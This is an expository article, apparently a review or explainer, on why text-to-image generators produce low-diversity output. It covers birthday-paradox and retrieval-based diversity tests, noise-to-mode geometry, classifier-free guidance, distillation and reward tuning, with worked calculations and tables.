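Exact duplicates almost never occur, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. They generated batches of s images, used a computer to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and checked those pairs by eye. If at least half the batches contained a near-duplicate, they estimated that the generator could make about s² different images. The exact formula gives about 0.72 s², a minor difference for such a rough test.

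"Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution? An Empirical Study" reports a birthday paradox test of GANs trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs. With DCGAN, batches of 400 had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests it can produce at most about 160,000 (400 squared) different faces. Another GAN, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to reach the same chance, which suggests about a million. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so the models were not just copying. These GANs are now very old, and the results are not evidence about current models.

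When some images are more likely than others, an estimate based on duplicates can be far below the number of images that the generator can make. The chance that two draws match is Σp², where p is the probability of each image, so the duplicate rate gives an estimate of 1/Σp². This is the number of equally likely images that would produce matches at the same rate, which is the same kind of effective number as RKE.

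Arora and Zhang give an extreme example, in which a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from an enormous variety. That image appears at least twice in 61% of batches of 20, so the test would estimate about 400 different images. They accept this as a limitation, but argue that such an imbalance would be a failure of training anyway.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a review, reports their claim that the test works even for highly uneven data. The claim is true in one direction, because if a few images make up most of the output, duplicates will soon appear, however uneven the images' probabilities are. But duplicates do not prove that the generator can make only a few images. It is safer to conclude that DCGAN's faces were as repetitive as draws from a collection of roughly 100,000 equally likely ones. DCGAN may have been able to make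 many more faces that rarely appeared.

The test also doesn't measure mode coverage. Two different pictures of boxer dogs are not duplicates, so a generator that produced endlessly varied boxer dogs but no human boxers would pass. Poor images can also interfere with the test. When Arora and Zhang tried it on bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern. These corrupted images made up 43 of the 900 samples.

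### The Image Retrieval Score

Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, use repeats differently. For each generated image, they find the most similar training image according to a feature extractor. A training image counts as learned if it is the closest match for at least one generated image. The Image Retrieval Score (IRS) is the share of training images that are learned.

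In a small sample this share is low even for a perfect generator, because 1,000 generated images can match at most 1,000 training images. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore estimate what the share would be with unlimited sampling. They assume that the generator can reach s training images and that all s are equally likely. The chance that n draws match exactly k different training images is then

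P(k) = S(n, k) × s! / ((s − k)! sⁿ)

where S(n, k) is the number of ways to sort n draws into k groups with none left empty. Their estimate is the value of s that makes the observed k most likely. If ten draws match six different images, the best estimate is eight. If they match seven, it is 12. If there are no repeats at all, the estimate rises to the maximum allowed, which is the size of the training set.

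Dombrowski and colleagues compared 1,277 frames from real heart ultrasound videos outside the training set with the 7,465 training videos. The frames matched 1,159 different training videos, or only 16%, but there were so few repeats that the estimated coverage was 86%. Generated frames matched only 692 training videos, and their estimated coverage was 12.3%.

Even the real frames did not reach 100%. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute such gaps to feature extractors that fail to capture all the differences between images. In a test on real ImageNet photographs with twice as many query images as training images, the equal-probability formula predicts that 86% of the training images should be matched, but the nine extractors matched between 41% and 73%. Both the lowest and highest figures came from data2vec, with two different measures of distance.

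The extractors are probably not the only cause. A training image with few others nearby is the closest match for more queries than one with many neighbors, so some images are more likely to be matched than others even when both sets come from the same distribution. If each image were just a point on a line, so no extractor was needed, the expected result of this test would be 75% instead of 86%.

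Dombrowski and colleagues correct for the gap by dividing the estimate for generated images by the estimate for real ones. This gives 14.3% for the ultrasound model. The corrected score is no longer a true percentage of the training set, and one of their own models scored 151% on a dataset of faces.

When applied to the skewed ten-mode generator, the same estimate is too low for small samples. It is two after ten draws that show two modes, seven after 100 draws that show seven, and ten after 1,000 draws that show all ten. The estimate is supposed to describe unlimited sampling, but it rises with the sample size because, under the equal-probability assumption, repeats of a common mode count as evidence that no modes remain unseen.

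The same problem affects a test of gender diversity in pictures of people with various jobs. A finite sample can show that a gender is rare, but not that it will never appear. Yet Dombrowski and colleagues predict that the models "will only ever reach 50 percent diversity", which would mean that one gender is missing entirely.

The strongest evidence for the score comes from an experiment that removed whole classes from a set of real ImageNet photographs. The score fell almost in proportion to the number of classes, whereas recall never rose above about 0.8 and Coverage was much too high when few classes remained. The experiment shows that the score can detect dropped modes, but because the remaining classes all had the same number of images, it does not test how the score responds when modes are only underweighted.

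This matters for their main finding, that no image generator they tested in 2024 exceeded 77% of the diversity of the ImageNet training data. They interpret this as a limit that no amount of sampling would overcome. But they used only 50,000 generated images, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. Under the equal-probability assumption, a generator that could reach all of them would produce about 960 repeats in 50,000 draws, and one that could reach 77% would produce about 1,250. A generator that could reach every training image, but matched half of them about 3.4 times as often as the other half, would also produce about 1,250. A score of 77% is therefore good evidence that a generator's output is less evenly distributed than its training data, but it doesn't show that 23% of the data is missing.

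## Why can very different starting noise give similar images?

The distance between two starting noises is a poor predictor of whether they lead to different modes. If four seeds all give dogs for "A famous boxer", replacing them with four noises that differ as much as possible therefore helps less than one might expect.

### Each mode has its own region of noise

A flow model solves dx/dt = v(x, t) in small steps. Each step of size h changes a half-finished image x at time t to x + h·v(x, t) at time t + h, and the steps continue until time 1. Morshed and Boddeti used 28 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.

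Each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so every mode has its own region of noise. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution of images the push-forward of the noise. A mode's weight depends on the probability of its region, not the region's width. Gaussian noise is less dense far from its centre, so a region there can be very wide and still hold only 2% of the probability.

Suppose the noise is a single number drawn from a standard bell curve, and an image is a point on a line. Athletes make up 2% of the images and cluster around 0, while dogs make up 98% and cluster around 10, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The paths of a flow cannot cross, because the velocity at any point and time has only one value. Points on a line therefore stay in order, so the lowest 2% of the noise, below about −2.05, must become athletes.

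| Starting noise | Final position | Image |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0.6 | Athlete |
| −2.0 | 8.6 | Dog |
| −1.5 | 9.2 | Dog |
| 3 | 11.5 | Dog |

The noise values −1.5 and 3 both give dogs even though they are 4.5 apart. The values −2.1 and −2.0 are only 0.1 apart, but one gives an athlete and the other a dog.

The velocity helps explain why the rare mode needs such unusual noise. In flow matching, the ideal velocity points from the half-finished image towards the average of all the images it could still become. At time 0 that is the average of the whole target, which is 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so almost every point starts by moving towards the dogs. Only the points that started at low enough values are still near the athletes when the two groups separate.

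### Why spreading the noise out gains little

The starting noise has thousands of dimensions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, starts a 512×512-pixel image from 16,384 random numbers. Two independent noise vectors with d numbers each are about √(2d) apart, which is 181 here, and this distance typically varies by only about 1 from pair to pair. Any two seeds are therefore almost equally far apart, whether or not their images look alike.

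Jia, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Couple to Control*, worked out how much farther apart a set of noises can be. They draw K independent vectors u₁ to u_K, subtract the average ū from each, and rescale:

z_i = √(K/(K − 1)) × (u_i − ū)

Each z_i is still ordinary Gaussian noise on its own, but every pair now has a correlation of −1/(K − 1), which is provably the most negative correlation that all the pairs can have at once. This multiplies the average squared distance by K/(K − 1), so for four images (K = 4) the typical distance rises from 181 to 209, or about 15%.

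They then generated three images for each of 2,000 prompts, once with independent noise and once with spread-out noise. If images changed in proportion to the noise, the distance between images would be 22% larger with spread-out noise.

| Model | Pixel distance, independent | Pixel distance, spread out | Vendi score, independent | Vendi score, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.126 | 0.156 | 2.913 | 2.921 |
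| SDXL | 0.087 | 0.105 | 2.853 | 2.866 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.142 | 0.167 | 2.726 | 2.753 |

The pixel distances rose by 18% to 24%, about as much as expected. The Vendi score, which can be at most 3 for three images, rose by less than 0.03. Across 2,000 prompts, these gains are far too consistent to be chance, and they have no downside. But they suggest that most of the extra distance came from differences in things like brightness and layout, not from new kinds of image.

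Arranging the noise also has limited benefit for rare modes. As Jia and colleagues point out, each image still has the same distribution as before, because each noise vector does. If athletes have a weight of 2%, a set of four images contains 0.08 athletes on average, however the noise is arranged. The chance of getting at least one athlete therefore cannot exceed 8%, and independent draws already give 7.8%. Arranging the noise can help much more with a mode that has a weight of 25%, because independent draws find it 68% of the time and a perfect arrangement could find it every time.

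For two images, the starting noises are farthest apart when they are z and −z. *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that such pairs give images with strongly opposed pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average correlation between the two images was −0.47, compared with 0.05 for independent noise. So the starting noise clearly shapes the picture. But images with opposed pixels can still show the same subject, such as a dark dog on a light background and a light dog on a dark one. In the one-dimensional example, z and −z both give dogs 96% of the time.

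Morshed and Boddeti showed the same problem with their toy target of ten modes. They replaced the usual Gaussian source with eight separate Gaussian clusters, so that points from different clusters would start far apart. Five draws reached only three modes, and points from different clusters ended up in the same mode.

Getting three modes from five draws is unsurprising, since a perfect model would average 3.8 with the weights used in the earlier examples (15% for each of the six common modes and 2.5% for each of the four rare ones). The convergence of distant points is more important, but some of it is unavoidable with those weights. Each cluster holds 12.5% of the noise, so a mode that makes up 15% of the images must come from at least two clusters.

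### The strain at the boundary

In the table of starting noises, two that are 0.1 apart produce images that are 8 apart. The generator has to stretch distances greatly at the boundary between two regions and hardly at all elsewhere. A map's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which it stretches any distance.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how large L must be. For two bell curves with standard deviation σ, centres a distance D apart, and weights λ and 1 − λ,

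L ≥ σ exp(D²/(8σ²) − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2)

Φ⁻¹(λ) is the point below which a standard bell curve has probability λ, such as −2.05 for λ = 2%. The table gives the smallest possible L when σ = 1.

| Distance between centres | Weights of 50% and 50% | Weights of 2% and 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 90 | 11 |
| 8 | about 3,000 | about 360 |
| 10 | about 270,000 | about 33,000 |

Modes with uneven weights need less stretching, because the boundary between them lies where the noise is thin. But the required L grows so fast with distance that uneven weights make little difference when modes are well separated. In the boxer example, the centres are 20 standard deviations apart, and L would have to exceed 10²⁰. Salmona and colleagues also proved that on a line the order-preserving map has the smallest possible L, so a different map would not lower this requirement.

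No continuous map can turn Gaussian noise into a target distribution with nothing between its modes. *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) gives a short proof. Gaussian noise fills a connected space, meaning one that is in one piece, and a continuous map sends a connected space to a connected set. That set cannot be split between two separate modes, so it would lie entirely in one and leave the other with no weight. The same restriction applies to a flow whose velocity has a finite Lipschitz constant.

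A smooth generator therefore has to either drop a mode or produce some images that belong to neither mode. For the prompt "A famous boxer", such an image might show a figure that is part dog and part athlete. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes the result as thin bridges of probability between the modes.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, used this to derive an upper limit on the precision of GANs. If two modes are D apart and the generator stretches distances by at most L, the regions of noise that produce them must be at least D/L apart. If D is 10 and L is 100, the gap is at least 0.1 wide. When the modes have equal weight, at least 4% of the noise falls in the gap and becomes in-between images. When one mode has a weight of 2%, the gap can hold as little as 0.5% of the noise, but that is still about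 one in-between image for every four from the rare mode. More modes create more boundaries, and Tanielian and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions about the regions, precision falls towards zero as a generator with fixed L covers more and more modes.

Salmona and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when they trained small models on two equal bell curves centred on −10 and 10. A variational autoencoder, another kind of single-pass generator, put many samples between the curves, while a GAN put few there but missed parts of the target. When they capped the GAN's L at 1, a common way to stabilise training, the GAN concentrated on one of the two modes. With L at about 5, 15 and 25, it began to produce both but became more prone to collapse during training. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), which is about robot control, also concludes that too much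 smoothing forces a generator into mode collapse.

The diffusion model in the same test had neither problem, even though its network stretched distances less than the GAN's did. Salmona and colleagues think this is probably because a diffusion model applies its network many times, and the stretch factors multiply. Fifty steps that each stretch distances by 29% stretch them by a factor of about 340,000, which is enough to produce two equal modes ten standard deviations apart.

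A model that produces both modes can still give them the wrong weights. Salmona and colleagues also trained the models on noisy copies of two images, a 3 and a 7, in equal numbers. The diffusion model generated both digits with little in between, but in the wrong proportions. The strain at the boundary can explain why a GAN drops a mode, but it is a weaker explanation for why a modern diffusion model generates only dogs.

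### In-between images from diffusion models

Diffusion models still produce some in-between images. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3. When they drew 100 million samples, a small share fell in the gaps, where there was no training data, which they called mode interpolation. With 25 modes on a square grid, the stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

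Aithal and colleagues traced the samples that fell between modes to the network's estimate of the score, which is the direction in which the probability of a noisy image rises fastest. A diffusion model estimates the score when it predicts noise. Halfway between two modes, the true score switches abruptly from pointing toward one to pointing toward the other. The network had learned a smoother switch, which left some samples between the modes. When the researchers generated samples with the true score instead, none fell there.

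More training data reduced the number of stray samples, as did widening the gap by moving the third curve from 3 to 4. The limit for GANs, where more distant modes mean more in-between images, assumes a fixed L for the whole map from noise to image. This result doesn't contradict that limit, because repeated steps let a diffusion model stretch distances much more where needed.

Aithal and colleagues found similar errors in images. They trained a model on simple pictures in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appeared at most once, and about 5% of its output contained the same shape twice. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with extra or missing fingers. The connection with interpolation is less direct in these images, because a hand with six fingers is not a blend of two photographs. The researchers showed that a group of faulty shape images lay between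 two groups of correct ones in the network's internal representation, but they argued mainly by analogy for the hands.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the explanation by changing how smooth the learned score was. On three bell curves, a setting that keeps the network's weights small made the score smoother, and more samples fell in the gaps between the curves. They then added a training penalty that pushes the score to change more sharply. The table shows the share of faulty images, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers or illegal chess positions. The latent model generates a compressed image, as Stable Diffusion does.

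| Training images | Pixel model | With the penalty | Latent model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| Chessboards | 71.0% | 56.0% | 11.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty helped in every case, though usually much less for the latent model. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In another test on hands, the pixel model's rate fell from 11.0% to 5.0%. On ImageNet, the latent model's precision rose from 0.56 to 0.68 and its recall from 0.41 to 0.51, so removing bad images did not reduce coverage. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also sharpens the score between modes, using its second derivatives.

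A perfectly sharp score would be undesirable, however, because a model that learned the exact score of its training set would only reproduce the training images. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) gives evidence that smoothing lets these models fill in the space between training examples and so create new images. This smoothing is useful between similar images, such as two photographs of boxer dogs, but harmful between very different ones, such as a dog and an athlete.

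### Finding images that new seeds miss

Even a region of noise that is rarely hit by chance is close to most starting noises. According to a classical theorem about Gaussian noise, which Salmona and colleagues build on, the points within a distance r of a region of any shape with probability p have a total probability of at least Φ(r + Φ⁻¹(p)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. If 2% of starting noises give an athlete, at least half of all starting noises lie within 2.05 of one that does, and at least 98% lie within 4.1. By comparison, two random starting noises in Stable Diffusion 1.5 are typically about 181 apart.

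A small step is therefore enough, but only if it goes in the right direction. With 16,384 dimensions, a random step of length 4 moves the noise only about 0.03 along any particular direction, so a search that can calculate the right direction is far more effective than one that guesses.

In *Same Meaning, Different Pictures*, Mahapatra and Forsyth (2026) compared a search of this kind with changing the seed. They started with an anchor image generated from a prompt such as "A snow-covered cabin in a quiet winter forest, daylight". They checked whether other images kept the same meaning using SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, is a network trained on images and text. An image passed if its SigLIP2 vector was within 0.30 of the anchor's, equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.955.

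For the baseline, they kept the prompt, changed the seed and discarded any image that failed the check. The search instead adjusted the noise to move each new image away from those it had already accepted. It measured difference with DINOv3, which responds to appearance, or with features from SAM 3D, which respond more to shape and layout. If g_e is the change in the noise that most increases this difference, and g_s is the change that most increases the SigLIP2 distance from the anchor, the search moved along

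p = g_e − (⟨g_e, g_s⟩ / ‖g_s‖²) g_s

where ⟨g_e, g_s⟩ measures how far the two directions agree. The subtraction removes the part of the step that would most directly change the meaning. The search also added some randomness, and its images had to pass the same SigLIP2 check.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, new seeds mostly repeated one composition with different details, while the search found other backgrounds, viewpoints and layouts. Examples from FLUX.2 klein and Qwen Image showed the same pattern. Mahapatra and Forsyth conclude that the models can make these other compositions but rarely do so from independent seeds.

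The numerical scores add little support. They measure how far each method's images were from the anchor in DINOv3 or SAM 3D features, and, as expected, each search did better than new seeds on the features it was maximising. The pictures are better evidence, because a reader can see that the viewpoint has changed, but they cover only a few prompts. The comparison also matched the number of accepted images rather than the computing time, so a much longer run of ordinary seeds might have found some of the same pictures.

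An image that the search can reach may also have almost no probability in the learned distribution. The search's only stated constraint is on meaning, so it could end at a noise sample that a Gaussian would almost never produce. To show that seeds are missing a substantial mode, someone would have to estimate how likely Gaussian noise is to lead to it.

The check on meaning also limits what the search can find. If the anchor for "A famous boxer" shows a dog, an image of an athlete would probably fail the check, so the search would look for more varied boxer dogs and miss the athletes.

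## Why do image generators concentrate on one kind of image?

Unbalanced training data, the GAN objective, distillation and tuning on human preferences all change the distribution the network learns, and a user cannot switch them off. Guidance and prompt wording change only how the trained network turns noise into images, so a user can undo their effects by changing the guidance setting or the prompt. Drawing more seeds corrects none of these causes, because each new image comes from the same narrowed distribution.

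### Training data and the GAN objective

A generator that matches its training data perfectly also copies any imbalance in it. If 98% of the training images captioned "boxer" show dogs, such a generator draws an athlete in only one image out of fifty on average. Teotia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the attributes of a model's images and those of its training images, which suggests that much of the low diversity comes from the training data.

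Developers often train a finished model further on a smaller set of carefully chosen images, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), as this stage goes on, output collapses towards the most frequent training patterns, and the images become sharper but more conventional. If the chosen images are less varied than the original data, the model may simply be reproducing their narrower range.

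The GAN objective also contributes to the problem, because the generator's part of it, E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], averages only over generated images. A kind of image that the generator never makes therefore adds nothing to its loss. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator rates most realistic. Only the discriminator can push it to cover other modes. For example, the discriminator can learn that dogs are too common among the generated images and rate them lower. Collapse occurs when this correction comes too late, as with the outdated discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues warned about. Diffusion training avoids this problem because it starts from real images, so neglecting one kind of image raises the loss directly.

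### Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

The same contrast appears in two ways of measuring how far a generator's distribution Q is from a target P:

forward KL = Σ P(m) log(P(m)/Q(m))

reverse KL = Σ Q(m) log(Q(m)/P(m))

*TMPO* (2026) explains that the forward version becomes infinite if Q gives no weight to a mode that P contains. This makes the objective mode-covering, because the generator has to give every mode some weight. In the reverse version, a mode that Q leaves out contributes zero, so the objective is mode-seeking. The generator can settle on one mode with a limited penalty, but the penalty is heavy for producing images that are very unlikely under the target.

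Suppose the target for "A famous boxer" is 70% dogs and 30% athletes.

| Generator's output | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 100% dogs | infinite | 0.36 |
| 42% dogs, 18% athletes, 40% smeared figures | 0.51 | infinite |

Both measures are zero only when Q equals P, so a mode-seeking objective does not make collapse inevitable. The objective matters when the generator cannot match the target exactly. Rare modes are then most at risk, because dropping a mode with a weight of 2% adds only 0.02 to the reverse KL.

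*TMPO* also argues that forward KL has an advantage over reverse KL, because a small forward KL, δ, guarantees that no mode's weight is wrong by more than √(δ/2). But the same bound holds for reverse KL. It is also weak for rare modes, since δ would have to be below 0.0008 to rule out the loss of a mode with 2% weight.

### How guidance can turn 70% into 97%

Guidance needs two predictions of the noise in a half-finished image, one with the prompt and one without. As *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes, developers train one network to make both by leaving out the prompt at random during training. To generate an image, the program combines the predictions:

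ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + s × (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅))

Here c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and s is the guidance strength. Setting s to 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes.

At each noise level, this formula corresponds to a reweighted distribution. Applied to finished images, the same idea gives an idealised density:

p_s(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) × (p(x|c)/p(x))^(s−1)

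The term p(x|c) is the probability of an image given the prompt, and p(x) is its probability without one. Guidance therefore favours images that the prompt makes much more likely.

Suppose the prompt gives 70% dogs and 30% athletes without guidance, and the two are equally common among images in general. Then p(x) cancels out, and at s = 4 the weights are in the ratio 0.7⁴ to 0.3⁴, or 0.2401 to 0.0081. Dogs rise to about 97% and athletes fall to about 3%.

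| Guidance strength | Dogs | Athletes | Batches of four with only dogs | Draws for a 95% chance of an athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 24% | 9 |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | 88% | 91 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99% | 1,130 |

Guidance favours the meaning that the prompt makes more likely than it is among images in general, even if that meaning is the less common one. If dogs outnumber athletes 7 to 3 among images in general, the prompt has not changed the balance, and guidance leaves it at 70% dogs and 30% athletes. But if dogs outnumber athletes 9 to 1, the prompt has made athletes relatively more likely, and guidance at s = 4 would raise their share from 30% to 96%.

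### What real samplers do with guidance

Real samplers only approximate this density. At each step, guidance combines two noisy distributions, which gives a different result from combining the clean distributions and then adding noise. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) proves that two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, can both miss the idealised density, and that they agree with each other only without guidance. In one simple example at high guidance strength s, the variance of the output is about 1/s for DDPM and 1/2ˢ for DDIM, or about 0.1 and 0.001 at s = 10.

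In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) exactly solved a simplified model sampled without added randomness. The model assumes that images for a prompt are distributed as several bell curves, and images without a prompt as a single bell curve centred between them. The researchers chose a single curve because real models produce much worse images without a prompt, which suggests a cruder picture of the data. In this simplified model, guidance pushes the modes farther apart and shifts probability towards the image produced from starting noise of all zeros.

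Their solution also shows how far the idealised density can be from the real output. For two well-separated modes on a line, it implies that a mode with weight w ends up with weight Φ(√s × Φ⁻¹(w)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. The 30% meaning falls to 15% at s = 4 and 8% at s = 7, compared with 3% and 0.3% under the idealised density, so guidance still favours the dogs, but much less than that density implies.

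Pfrommer and colleagues tested the predicted direction of the shift on the image model FLUX-Klein-9B. They chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two modes, such as a subject facing left or right, and generated images from the same 512 starting noises at each guidance strength. Setting the noise to zero gave badly distorted images, so they removed only its coarse structure. As guidance rose, more of the images fell in the mode that this near-zero noise produced, although some still fell in the other mode even at high strengths. This is good evidence that guidance can unbalance an even split, but weaker evidence that the zero-noise image determines which mode gains, because the idealised density can also magnify a small initial imbalance. At a strength of 12, it would turn a 52–48% split into 72–28%.

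The loss of weaker modes seems to begin early in generation. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* finds that guidance first speeds half-finished images towards the average of everything the prompt allows. As the modes separate, this early shift can leave fewer images in the regions that lead to weaker modes, even though the size of those regions does not depend on the guidance strength. Late in the process, guidance also pulls the images within each mode closer together, which reduces variety even when every mode survives.

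Morshed and Boddeti measured the effect on a flow model that generates ImageNet classes at 256×256 pixels:

| Guidance strength | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

Increasing guidance strength up to 2 raises precision but lowers recall, and increasing it further to 4 lowers both. The fall in precision fits a simple example in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), in which strong guidance made the clusters of samples too narrow and moved some of them to regions of low probability under the original distribution. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that recall and Vendi scores also fell for Stable Diffusion 1.4 as guidance rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

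Guidance may move generated images out of the sparse edges of the real data, which lowers recall, and into its crowded parts, where more real images have a generated match. That would explain both these results and the slight rise in coverage with stronger guidance in *CADMA*.

Guidance also makes the "boxer" result harder to interpret. Morshed and Boddeti used the default strengths, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 8 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Under the idealised density, at a strength of 7, a meaning with a weight of 30% before guidance would be missing from a set of 100 draws about 77% of the time. The absence of a second meaning in Stable Diffusion 3's images therefore does not prove that the network gives it little weight without guidance. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed both meanings at a higher strength, so the guidance setting alone cannot explain the difference between the models.

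### Distillation into a few steps

Distillation trains a student model to generate an image in about four steps, where its teacher takes dozens. The distilled versions of FLUX.2 and SDXL mentioned earlier give similar images for different seeds. The training objective may be part of the reason. A common method, distribution matching distillation (DMD), aims to minimise the reverse KL divergence between the student's distribution and the teacher's.

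*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The student generates an image and the program adds noise to it. The teacher estimates how to change the noisy image to make it more probable under the teacher's distribution. A helper network, trained on the student's output, makes the same estimate for the student's distribution. Training then uses the difference between the two estimates to adjust the student. Every comparison starts from an image the student made, so if the student never draws athletes, nothing directly corrects their absence.

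The clearest measurements of this effect come from video. *DistillAlign* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) first trained students with consistency distillation, a mode-covering method that fits the endpoints of the teacher's paths and tends to give blurrier results, and then applied DMD. The Coverage score, calculated with the teacher's videos in place of real ones, fell after DMD in all four combinations of training data and teacher tested. In the combination with the best final quality, it fell from 0.648 to 0.527.

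Li and colleagues also followed one DMD run for 2,500 steps. The Vendi score fell steadily from 1.319 to 1.272. The quality score rose from 82.60 to 84.74 in the first 1,000 steps and then dropped to 83.90, so the later training reduced both variety and quality. Adding the mode-covering objective to DMD preserved more of the teacher's coverage, which supports the view that DMD's own objective causes some of the loss.

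For images, Tang and colleagues traced much of the loss of diversity to the first step. They took a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and replaced its first step with the teacher's path over the same interval, leaving the other three steps unchanged. They then trained a small correction, called ReSeed, that acts only during the first step and moves the unfinished image closer to what the teacher would have produced at that point. The table gives the average diversity for 100 prompts with ten images each, defined as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between DINOv3 features.

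| | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Teacher, 28 steps | 0.269 |
| Student, 4 steps | 0.214 |
| Teacher's first step, then the student's last three | 0.312 |
| Student with ReSeed | 0.294 |

The student's last three steps can evidently produce varied images if the first step gives them varied starting points, so the student could still produce much of the missing variety. The first step plausibly loses variety because, in a four-step model, it covers a large part of the path from noise to image, and the image's overall layout takes shape there. If that step turns different noises into similar intermediate results, the later steps can do little to make the final images differ.

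ReSeed adds only 72,192 trainable parameters to a network with about two billion. It also raised diversity by 48.3% for a four-step student of FLUX.1-dev. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) fits the first step to a target from the teacher during distillation itself and uses DMD only for the later steps. In a study with 50 prompts, ten participants consistently preferred this method's images to those of ordinary DMD for diversity.

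The repaired student is more diverse than its teacher, so a high diversity score does not mean that it matches the teacher's distribution. Some of the extra variety may be unwanted. ReSeed slightly lowered the score for how well images match their prompts, from 0.344 to 0.340, but FID improved from 37.4 to 33.5, which suggests that the added diversity does not come mainly from bad images.

The teacher's diversity is also a modest standard, because the teacher ran at guidance strength 7. A student that learns to reproduce guided images has the effect of guidance built into its weights, so users cannot remove it by turning the strength down.

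### Tuning on preferences and rewards

Developers also tune models to maximise a reward, which is a score from an automatic check or from a network trained on people's choices between images. If nothing else constrained the model, the best strategy would be to produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Many methods therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually a reverse KL. The ideal result is then

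p_tuned(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model draws dogs and athletes equally often, and dogs score 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, dogs rise to 88%. With β = 0.02, they rise to 99.3%. A small difference in reward can thus nearly eliminate a meaning, even if the people who supplied the preferences would have accepted either picture.

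Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, explain how Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for flow models, can make a model's images more alike. The model generates 24 images for a prompt, and training makes the paths to images with above-average rewards more likely. The distribution of starting noise stays the same, but the map from noise to image changes. Because the network responds smoothly to its input, nearby noise samples also begin to produce the rewarded images, so many seeds give similar results.

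If so, images for the same prompt should become less varied wherever the success rate rises, as Zhang and Liu predict, because a seed that now produces a rewarded image no longer produces its earlier one. Some of this loss is desirable, since the original model's wrong images also add variety.

Zhang and Liu compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after tuning on GenEval, a test of whether images show the requested objects, colours and positions. For prompts about position, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", tuning raised the success rate from 16% to 94% and made some images possible in practice for the first time. For 31 of these 100 prompts, the original model failed in all 32 draws, while the tuned model succeeded 93% of the time. On single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, tuning mostly made existing successes more frequent. A single image from the tuned model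 was about as likely to be correct as the best of four to ten from the original.

The penalty can preserve the original model's narrowness as well as its variety. For the prompt "a purple bear", the original model and the model tuned with the penalty both generated a toy bear on every seed. A model tuned without the penalty generated the animal, but always in the same pale style.

Rewards based on human taste can also make images for different prompts more alike. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested FLUX.1-dev with 3,200 prompts that asked for particular faces, styles, layouts or lighting. They tuned the model with three methods, using HPS-v2.1, a reward network trained on human preferences. The table also shows results with an added CLIP-based reward for matching the prompt. Lower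 scores are better for faces, and higher scores are better for the rest.

| | Original FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | Flow-GRPO with the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.276 |
| Styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.133 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.506 |
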